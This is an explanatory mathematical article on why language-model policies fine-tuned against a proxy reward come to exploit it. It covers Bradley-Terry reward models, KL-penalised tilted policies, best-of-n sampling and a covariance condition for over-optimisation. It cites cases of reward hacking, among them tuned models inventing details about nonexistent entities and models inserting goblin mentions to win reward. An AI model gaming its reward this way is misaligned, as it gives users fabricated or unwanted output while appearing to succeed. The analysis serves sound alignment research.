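# Why policies fine-tuned on a reward come to exploit it: a mathematical account

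## What is being optimised, and what counts as reward hacking

Fine-tuning on a reward is a stage in the training of language models and image generators. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes its answer by drawing from those probabilities piece by piece. Developers first train it to imitate an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Imitating the web is a different task from answering a question helpfully, so they then score the model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. They can train image generators in a similar way, scoring pictures instead of answers. The score is the *reward*. When it comes from people's judgements, the procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

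Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that human judges preferred the answers of a model tuned with this procedure, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to those of GPT-3, an untuned model more than a hundred times as large. But the reward only approximates what the developers want, so if training goes on long enough, the score can keep climbing while the answers stop improving or get worse.

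We treat the model as a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses. We write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy produces response $y$, a text or an image, when the prompt is $x$. The *base policy*, $\pi_0$, is the model before reward fine-tuning.

### From comparisons to a score

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a pipeline that later systems have followed in outline. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers to a set of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which gave them the base policy. Labelers then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team fitted a *reward model* to these comparisons, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In the last step, a reinforcement-learning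 algorithm drew prompts, generated answers from the policy, scored them with the reward model and shifted the policy towards the answers that scored well. The reward model replaces the labelers in this step, which makes the training affordable but limits its quality to that of the reward model.

Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

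$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters until the formula assigns high probability to the labelers' choices; the loss for each comparison is $-\ln P$ of the observed choice. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero.

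Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions behind the formula. Each response has a single fixed value, and each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias and picks whichever response looks better. If the differences between biases follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula; if they follow a normal distribution, the formula is slightly different. The curve is chosen mostly for convenience. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a broader family. The assumption of a single value per response matters more, because a model that makes it cannot represent two groups of people who want different things.

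Current systems may combine several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on a weighted set of reward signals. One update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to that set. Each response still receives a combined score, so the same mathematics applies.

### Two rewards and a distance

The score that training maximises is the *proxy reward*, $\hat r(x,y)$. The *true reward*, $r(x,y)$, is the quality that the designers want. Training never observes it, and outside of controlled experiments nobody can write it down. The difference is the *reward error*:

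$$e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r(x,y).$$

A positive error means that the proxy overrates the response. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines the same gap with the opposite sign. Scores have no natural zero, so the subtraction makes sense only on a common scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, deal with this by shifting each reward model's scores so that the base policy's average is zero.

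Fine-tuning tries to raise the *expected reward*, the average score of the responses that the policy produces. For a single prompt this is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \hat r(x,y)$, and training averages it over many prompts. It splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[e].$$

A policy can raise the left-hand side by giving better responses or by giving more overrated ones. Training sees only the sum.

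An invented example with two possible answers to one question shows the quantities at work.

| | Correct answer | Confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reward error | 0 | 1.5 |
| Probability, base policy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability, tuned policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the base policy, the expected proxy reward is 1.05 and the expected true reward is 0.9. Under the tuned policy, the expected proxy reward rises to 1.25 and the expected true reward falls to 0.5. The reward model is the same in both cases, so the average error grows from 0.15 to 0.75 only because the mix of answers has changed.

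How far did the policy move? The standard measure is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler):

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

In the example, the KL divergence is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1) = -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, and it is not symmetric, since swapping them in the formula gives 0.37. A policy that always gave the wrong answer would be $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats from the base policy. A policy that gave only responses that the base policy produced once in ten thousand tries would be 9.2 nats away, so even very unusual behaviour can have a modest KL divergence.

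Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this quantity from the reward during training to limit over-optimisation. The penalty keeps the policy near the base policy, and the policy that best balances reward against penalty is a reweighted version of the base policy.

### Why the error is never zero

Reward models usually have few comparisons per response to learn from. Sun and colleagues contrast them with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by the same formula. One such leaderboard used 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, more than 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, far too few to estimate its score separately, so the reward model has to infer the score from the response's resemblance to others. Sun and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the true reward, up to a constant, as comparisons accumulate.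 Their proof assumes a smooth true reward and applies only to the region that the comparisons sample. Fine-tuning changes which responses the policy tends to write, and most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparison data came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. A reward model that is accurate on the base policy's responses can therefore be inaccurate on those of the tuned policy.

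Labels are noisy as well. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy. Labels are least reliable when the two responses are close in quality. Sun and colleagues work through a case in which annotators compare two random responses to one prompt. The share of correct labels ranges from about 67% to 84%, depending on how much the responses differ in quality and how discerning the annotators are. Independent errors average out with more data, but if most labelers share a preference, such as for a confident tone, the reward model learns that preference more precisely from a larger dataset.

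A reward model also has limited capacity. Gao and colleagues separated label noise from other causes of error by replacing the human labelers with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the truth, and training smaller proxy models on its choices. The labels contained no noise, because the response with the higher gold score always won, but the proxies still fell short of the gold model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they did little better than chance, and above that larger proxies generally improved faster than smaller ones. So a reward model can have errors even when its labels have no noise, and human preferences are presumably harder for a network to copy than the scores of another network of the same design.

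Even plentiful data determines the order of responses more accurately than the difference between their scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference is the logarithm of the odds that one response beats the other. Misjudging a 50% chance of winning as 51% shifts the estimated difference by 0.04, while misjudging 99% as 98% shifts it by 0.70. For this reason, Sun and colleagues advise comparing responses that are fairly close in quality. Perfectly consistent labels make the difference even harder to estimate, because a response that always wins could be ahead by any amount. Gao and colleagues had this problem with their noiseless labels and rescaled the proxy scores afterwards.

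A proxy reward that orders responses correctly is enough for picking the best of several finished responses, but not for comparing policies by their expected reward. Sun and colleagues' argument that order is all one needs therefore holds only for the first task. Suppose three responses have true rewards 0, 2 and 3, and proxy rewards 0, 2 and 10, so the proxy orders them correctly. A policy that gives the worst and best responses with equal probability has an expected proxy reward of 5 and an expected true reward of 1.5. A policy that always gives the middle response has an expected reward of 2 on both measures, so it is worse by the proxy but better by the true reward. The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter under a KL penalty because the penalty stops the policy from putting all its probability on the best response.

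All of this applies beyond learned reward models, because developers also train on proxies that software computes, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a final answer matches the key. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a test suite checks only some of what a specification requires, and counts as proxy error both the requirements that the tests omit and those that they assess wrongly. Wang and colleagues describe a mathematics checker that looks only at final answers, and so gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented working. A score can rank every response correctly if the task is narrow enough, but developers seldom want only what such a score checks.

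### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and over-optimisation

People use these three terms almost interchangeably, but they name different things.

*Goodhart's law* is a maxim about measures in general, not just those used in machine learning. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law does not describe when the breakdown happens or how bad it is.

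*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy gains proxy reward by doing something that does not increase the true reward. For example, a policy may pad its answers because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. Some researchers reserve the term for cases in which the true reward falls, but the broader sense also covers cases in which it stays the same.

*Over-optimisation* is the regime of training in which further optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The true reward usually rises at first, peaks and then declines. Nathan Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy can score well on new prompts too, because the flaw is in the proxy reward itself.

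Reward hacking can occur without over-optimisation. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tuned models from three families against proxy reward models and evaluated them with separate gold reward models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Gold reward levelled off rather than falling, so monitoring it for a decline would not have revealed the hacking. Under a proxy that favoured confident, specific details, the tuned policies invented details about nonexistent entities in 97% to 100% of the test questions.

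Reward hacking also happens outside the laboratory. In *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026), OpenAI traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favour answers containing those words. OpenAI does not use the term reward hacking, but the behaviour fits the definition because mentioning the creatures raised the score and nobody had wanted the models to do it.

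That reward presumably did favour nerdy writing, much as InstructGPT's reward models agreed with labelers on roughly seven pairs in ten. Why does maximising a mostly correct score produce wrong outputs, when we might expect its occasional errors to average out over many thousands of prompts?

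## The training objective and the policy that maximises it

Training changes the policy's mix of responses, so errors in the reward need not average out the way they would if the mix stayed the same. We can derive an exact formula for this change. We consider a single prompt and drop $x$ from the notation, since the result holds for each prompt separately.

Suppose first that training maximised the expected proxy reward and nothing else. The best policy would then give the top-scoring response every time, because any probability placed elsewhere lowers the average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would occur even with a perfect reward: a model asked for a story would always tell the same one. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

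$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The first term is the expected proxy reward. The second is the KL divergence from the base policy times the *KL coefficient* $\beta$, which is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence.

In the two-answer example from the previous section, moving from the base policy to the even split raises the expected proxy reward from 1.05 to 1.25 and the KL divergence from the base policy from 0 to 0.51 nats. The base policy has no penalty, so its objective is 1.05 for any $\beta$. The even split's objective is 0.74 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.20 at $\beta = 0.1$, so the move improves the objective only at the smaller $\beta$.

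Korbak and colleagues also write the penalty for each response separately, which turns the reward into $\hat r(y) - \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$. The penalty grows slowly as a response becomes more likely. It is $4.6\beta$ for a response that has become a hundred times more likely, and only $6.9\beta$ for one that has become a thousand times more likely.

### Deriving the optimal policy

Let $t = 1/\beta$, which we call the *optimisation strength*, and define the *tilted policy*

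$$\pi_t(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{t \hat r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{t \hat r(y)}.$$

It multiplies each response's base probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the proxy reward, and $Z$ rescales the results to add up to 1. To see that this policy maximises $J$, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$\hat r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \ln Z.$$

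Now put this expression into the objective in place of $\hat r$. The base policy cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi_t}{\pi_0} - \ln \frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right] = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi = \pi_t$ and positive otherwise. So the maximum is $\beta \ln Z$, and only the tilted policy attains it. The identity is classical. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) give similar short proofs.

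The even split in the example is the tilted policy for $\beta \approx 0.23$. At that value, the wrong answer's extra half point of reward multiplies its odds by 9, which cancels the base policy's nine-to-one odds in favour of the correct answer.

The derivation also shows that any other policy $\pi$ falls short of the objective's maximum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$. A policy within 0.1 reward units of the maximum is therefore within 0.1 nats of $\pi_t$ when $\beta = 1$, but may be a full nat away when $\beta = 0.1$. Real training searches only among the policies that the network can represent, and the derivation does not determine how close it gets to $\pi_t$.

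Some researchers limit the KL divergence instead of penalising it, and maximise the expected reward subject to that limit. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that this problem also has a unique solution, which is again a tilted policy, with $t$ chosen so that the KL divergence equals the limit. Changing the limit therefore moves the optimum along the same curve of policies as changing $\beta$.

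Along this curve the proxy reward never falls below its starting value. If we average the expression for $\hat r(y)$ above under $\pi_t$ and then under $\pi_0$, and subtract, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r] = \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_t)\right],$$

a result of Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. For the even split the two divergences are 0.51 and 0.37 nats, and $0.23 \times 0.88 = 0.20$, which is indeed the rise from 1.05 to 1.25. The true reward has no such guarantee.

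### When the formula holds, and its two limits

The derivation requires $Z$ to be finite. This always holds for text of limited length, because there are finitely many possible responses, and it holds in any setting where the score has a ceiling. With infinitely many responses and no ceiling, whether $Z$ is finite depends on how quickly high scores become rare under the base policy. Choi and colleagues require the average of $(1 + |\hat r|)\,e^{t\hat r}$ under the base policy to be finite. If the share of base responses scoring above $s$ shrinks like $e^{-2s}$, then $Z$ is finite only for $t < 2$, that is, for $\beta$ above one half. If the share shrinks more slowly than any exponential, $Z$ is infinite for every positive $t$, and no optimal policy exists because policies can make the objective arbitrarily large.

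As $t$ approaches 0, the penalty dominates, every weight approaches 1, and the tilted policy approaches the base policy. As $t$ grows without limit, all the probability concentrates on the top-scoring responses. If several tie for the top score, the probability is split among them in the same proportions as under the base policy. The penalty is meant to prevent this collapse of the distribution, but it only postpones it, by an amount that depends on $\beta$.

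Tilting cannot produce a response that has zero probability under the base policy. This excludes very little in practice, because a language model gives nearly every string a positive probability.

### How a reward error enters the exponent

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi_t(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\; e^{t(\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2))}.$$

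The optimal policy depends only on differences in reward, so the arbitrary zero point of the scores does not affect it. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and a value of $\beta$ therefore means little until we know the scale of the reward.

A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula has natural units, because $e^{\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)}$ is its estimate of the odds that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. At $\beta = 1$, the tilted policy multiplies the base policy's odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ by these preference odds. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by the preference odds raised to the tenth power. An estimated preference of 52% to 48% then more than doubles the policy's odds of the preferred answer, and a reward difference of one unit, which corresponds to a 73% preference, multiplies them by 22,026.

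We can now separate the proxy reward into the true reward and the reward error, $\hat r = r + e$:

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\; e^{t\, r(y)}\; e^{t\, e(y)}.$$

Quality and error affect the policy in the same way, with the same multiplier, so one point of undeserved reward raises a response's probability as much as one point of real quality. No term in the objective distinguishes between them, including the KL penalty, which depends only on the probabilities of responses.

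An error shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out, just as a shift in the zero point does. Only how much more the proxy overrates one response than another matters. Suppose the base policy gives a certain response once in 10,000 tries, and this response is exactly as good as the alternatives. Suppose also that the proxy scores the alternatives correctly but overrates this response by 1 or 2 units.

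| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor applied to its odds, error of 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 22,026 |
| Factor applied to its odds, error of 2 | 7.4 | 55 | 485 million |
| Its share of responses, error of 1 | 0.027% | 0.074% | 69% |
| Its share of responses, error of 2 | 0.074% | 0.54% | 99.998% |

Nobody would notice the reward model's error at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the same error dominates the policy's output. Testing the reward model on the base policy's responses would probably miss it, since it affects only one response in 10,000. Both coefficients are within the range that people study, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues vary their coefficient from 0.01 to 10.

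An overrated response usually also has a lower true reward, so the proxy prefers it only if the proxy's error exceeds that shortfall. In the two-answer example it does, and the proxy scores the confident wrong answer half a unit higher than the correct one. At $\beta = 0.1$, tilting the base policy by the true reward would cut the wrong answer to about five responses in a million, while tilting it by the proxy raises the wrong answer to 94% of responses.

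Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare these two optimal policies in general, one tilted by the true reward and the other by the proxy. They derive an exact expression for the true reward lost by using the proxy, in which the error appears only through the factor $e^{e(y)/\beta}$. They conclude that the impact of the proxy grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. This is true of the weight on a given response, but the loss need not grow exponentially, because it cannot exceed the range of the true reward. If the proxy and the true reward agree on which response is best, both policies converge on that response as $\beta$ approaches 0, and the loss falls back to zero. Whether the true reward falls as $\beta$ decreases depends on how the errors are related to the rewards, which the formula does not specify.

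### The reward as evidence

The tilted policy has the form of Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in light of evidence. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues treat the base policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward, $e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$, as the evidence. On this reading, fine-tuning approximates the revised distribution.

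The proof treats the exponentiated reward as a probability, which requires that no score be positive. If the reward is bounded above, we can meet this requirement by subtracting the maximum score from every score, which leaves the tilted policy unchanged. We can then sample exactly from the tilted policy by drawing a response $y$ from the base policy, keeping it with probability $e^{t(\hat r(y) - \hat r_{\max})}$, and otherwise discarding it and drawing again.

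In one of Korbak and colleagues' examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At $\beta = 1$, the tilted policy is the base policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Lowering $\beta$ below 1 amounts to counting the same judgement more than once. At $\beta = 0.1$, for example, the update raises the probability of being inoffensive to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had each passed the text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise contrasts strong penalties, which keep the update modest, with weak ones, which treat the observation as close to certain.

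On this reading, a reward error is false evidence. In the two-answer example, the prior odds are nine to one against the confident wrong answer. The proxy's evidence favours that answer by a factor of 148 at $\beta = 0.1$, which brings the odds to about 16 to 1 in its favour. A statistician who knew that the reward model was sometimes wrong would give its scores less weight, especially where it had little data. The standard objective gives a score extrapolated from a single distant comparison the same weight as one based on thousands.

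Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways fine-tuning can fail. The target distribution may not capture what people want, or training may not reach the target. Reward error is a failure of the first kind. Better training algorithms do not correct it, because they bring the policy closer to the tilted policy, which is the wrong target.

Exponentiating a reward is only one way to turn it into evidence for Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues call it the standard approach among several. For a rule such as "never use a swear word", they suggest giving forbidden texts a weight of 0 and all others a weight of 1. The update then has a natural end, because applying the same filter again changes nothing. An exponentiated reward has no such end, because one can always make $\beta$ smaller.

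### Best-of-n as a near substitute

Nobody can compute the tilted policy directly for a language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 pieces. Writing a response one piece at a time does not avoid the problem, because the exact probability of the next piece depends on a sum over all the ways the text could continue (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*).

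*Best-of-n* avoids the sum, and it needs no fine-tuning. One draws $n$ responses from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Let $F(y)$ be the share of base responses that score no higher than $y$. All $n$ draws score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^n$, and from this it follows that best-of-n has the distribution

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = n\, F(y)^{n-1}\, \pi_0(y),$$

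provided that no two responses tie and no single response has a noticeable probability. With $n = 16$, the very top of the scale becomes 16 times more likely and a response at the 90th percentile 3.3 times more likely. Everything below about the 83rd percentile becomes rarer, and a median response almost disappears.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor $n F^{n-1}$ over the selected responses. The average of $\ln F$ over them is $-1/n$, which gives

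$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_0) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 16$, the divergence is $2.77 - 0.94 = 1.84$ nats. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so moving far from the base policy in this way takes a very large number of them. With $n = 1{,}000$ the divergence is 5.9 nats, and each further doubling adds about 0.7.

Researchers, including Gao and colleagues, long used this formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound for a model with finitely many responses. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However large $n$ is, best-of-n can at most always give the better answer, and a policy that does so has a divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats from the base policy. At $n = 16$ the formula gives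 more than two and a half times the true divergence, and the gap grows without limit as $n$ increases.

The formula is exact when the scores vary continuously, with no ties. It is nearly exact when every response has a low probability, because the $n$ draws then seldom include the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response. If $n = 16$ and no response has a probability above one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore suitable for long answers but not for multiple-choice questions.

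Beirami and colleagues assume that no two responses have the same score, and the formula fails when scores tie, even if the responses are long. Suppose that the reward is 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and that a quarter of the base policy's programs pass. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking then moves at most $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats from the base policy, however large $n$ is. This limit follows from the correction for ties in Choi and colleagues. Beirami and colleagues credit later work with extending the upper bound to generators with continuous outputs, such as many image generators.

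Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that best-of-n comes close to the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence from the base policy. The win rate is how often the selected response beats a fresh response from the base policy, as judged by the reward used to select it. For best-of-n it is $n/(n+1)$, or 94% for $n = 16$, and no policy with the same KL divergence can exceed that by as much as one percentage point.

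The evidence about the reward itself is partly experimental. Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n and tilting become equivalent for long texts, but only for a reward that adds up piece by piece and a model that picks each piece of text independently of the others, which no real language model does. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 base responses per prompt to estimate the highest proxy reward attainable at each KL divergence for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely. Best-of-n, with $n$ up to 10,000, stayed on or near this limit throughout, while policies they trained by reinforcement learning fell well short of it.

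Best-of-n closely matches tilting for most responses, but the match can fail for rare ones. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, not their size, so an error of 2 has the same effect as an error of 200 if either would put the response on top. It also cannot make any response more than $n$ times as likely as under the reference policy, whereas tilting has no such fixed limit. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses best-of-n's limit to show that the reward model's rate of misjudged comparisons grows at most $n$-fold under best-of-n.

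In the earlier example, the base policy gives a response once in 10,000 tries and the proxy overrates it by 2 units. If the scores of all the other responses differ only by tiny amounts, best-of-16 gives this response 0.16% of the time. The tilted policy with the same KL divergence, 1.84 nats, has $\beta \approx 0.24$ and gives it 26% of the time. A sample of 10,000 base responses would contain it about once on average, and quite often not at all, so an experiment of the size that Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran could easily miss the difference.

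Some variants of best-of-$n$ also use the size of the scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a version that picks among the $n$ responses at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{t\hat r}$, and so approaches the tilted policy as $n$ grows. *ExpBoN* (2026) adds random noise to the selection, and its bound on the gap in expected reward shrinks by a constant factor with every extra sample. Khalaf and colleagues keep the plain best-of-$n$ rule but draw the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. When the proxy rewards are uniformly distributed between two values, this policy's KL divergence exceeds that of the tilted policy with the same expected reward by at most 0.007 nats. However, a uniform distribution has no outliers, and the two policies above differed because of an outlier.

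## When further optimisation lowers the true reward

A weaker penalty can make the answers better or worse, depending on which responses have reward errors. To find the exact condition, we gradually raise the optimisation strength $t$ and track the probability of each response.

### The covariance condition

The logarithm of the tilted policy is $\ln \pi_0(y) + t\,\hat r(y) - \ln Z$. Only the last two terms change with $t$. Differentiating $Z$ multiplies each term of its sum by $\hat r(y)$, so the derivative of $\ln Z$ is the policy's current average proxy reward. This gives

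$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \pi_t(y) = \hat r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\hat r].$$

A response becomes more likely as long as its proxy score is above the policy's current average, and less likely once the average rises above that score.

Now take any quantity $f(y)$ that we can attach to a response. Its average under the policy changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[f] = \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, f(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\hat r]\big) = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(f, \hat r).$$

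The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. Substituting the proxy reward and then the true reward for $f$, and using $\hat r = r + e$, we get

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, \mathbb{E}[\hat r] = \mathrm{Var}(\hat r), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}(r, \hat r) = \mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Cov}(r, e),$$

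with every average taken under the current policy $\pi_t$.

A variance is never negative, so the proxy reward rises at every $t$ until all the responses that the policy gives have the same score. The true reward falls exactly when

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, e) < -\mathrm{Var}(r).$$

For further optimisation to lower the true reward, errors have to favour bad responses strongly enough to outweigh the real differences in quality. If we fit a straight line to the error as a function of the true reward, its slope has to be below $-1$, so a response that is one unit worse must, on average, be overrated by more than one extra unit. A weaker tendency to favour bad responses does not lower the true reward. For example, the proxy $\hat r = r/2$ has an error of $-r/2$, which is perfectly negatively correlated with the true reward, but the slope is only $-\tfrac12$. Maximising this proxy has the same effect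 as maximising the true reward at a smaller $t$.

The size of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The true reward can therefore fall only if, among the responses the policy currently gives, the errors vary more than the true reward does. Optimisation can cause this by itself, since it makes overrated responses more common.

The average error, which is the gap between the proxy and true rewards, grows whenever $\mathrm{Cov}(e, \hat r) = \mathrm{Var}(e) + \mathrm{Cov}(r, e)$ is positive. This often holds while the true reward is still rising, so a widening gap does not mean that the answers are getting worse. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper, derives both this condition and the one for the true reward in a related case, where the tilting acts on the prompts and the policy's answers stay fixed.

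With many prompts, the rate of change is the average of the covariances *within* each prompt. Differences in score between prompts have no effect, because tilting never moves probability from one prompt to another. A reward model can look excellent on a pooled test set because it gives high scores to easy questions, which people also answer well, even if its scores covary negatively with quality among the answers to each question.

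### A positive covariance that turns negative

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt. The third is an exploit, which the base policy gives once in a thousand tries. It has the highest proxy reward but the lowest true reward.

| | Ordinary | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, base policy | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −1 |

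The tilted policy multiplies the three probabilities by $1$, $e^t$ and $e^{2t}$ and rescales them.

| t | β | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) | Exploit's probability | Cov(r, r̂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.6% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 3.2% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 1.36 | 12.3% | −0.05 |
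| 4 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.26 | 2.67 | 32.1% | −0.38 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.56 | −0.19 | 4.18 | 58.6% | −0.48 |

The proxy reward rises throughout. The true reward peaks at 0.49 when $t \approx 2.84$, where the exploit makes up about a tenth of the responses. Beyond $t \approx 4.4$ the true reward is lower than the starting policy's, and it approaches −1 as $t$ grows.

At first, most of the change comes from good responses replacing ordinary ones. At $t = 2$, the variance of the true reward is 0.31 and its covariance with the error is −0.14, so the average true reward is still rising. At $t = 3$, the variance is 0.49 and the covariance is −0.54, so the average true reward is falling. By $t = 4$, the average proxy reward has passed 1, the good response's score, so the good response is also losing probability to the exploit.

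Tests on the base policy would give no hint of this. There, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.95. Nor does the trend of the covariance give a warning. Differentiating once more gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r, \hat r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\!\left[(r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r])\,(\hat r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\hat r])^2\right],$$

which is negative when responses with unusual proxy scores tend to be worse than average. Under the base policy it is $+0.07$, because the good response is itself unusual and far more common than the exploit. A positive covariance under the base policy therefore guarantees only that the first small step of optimisation helps.

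If the proxy and the true reward follow a joint normal distribution under the base policy, tilting changes their averages but not their variances or covariance. The average true reward then changes at a constant rate in $t$, so it cannot rise and then fall. Over-optimisation after an initial improvement therefore requires a departure from joint normality, such as a small group of responses whose high proxy scores have a different relationship to the true reward.

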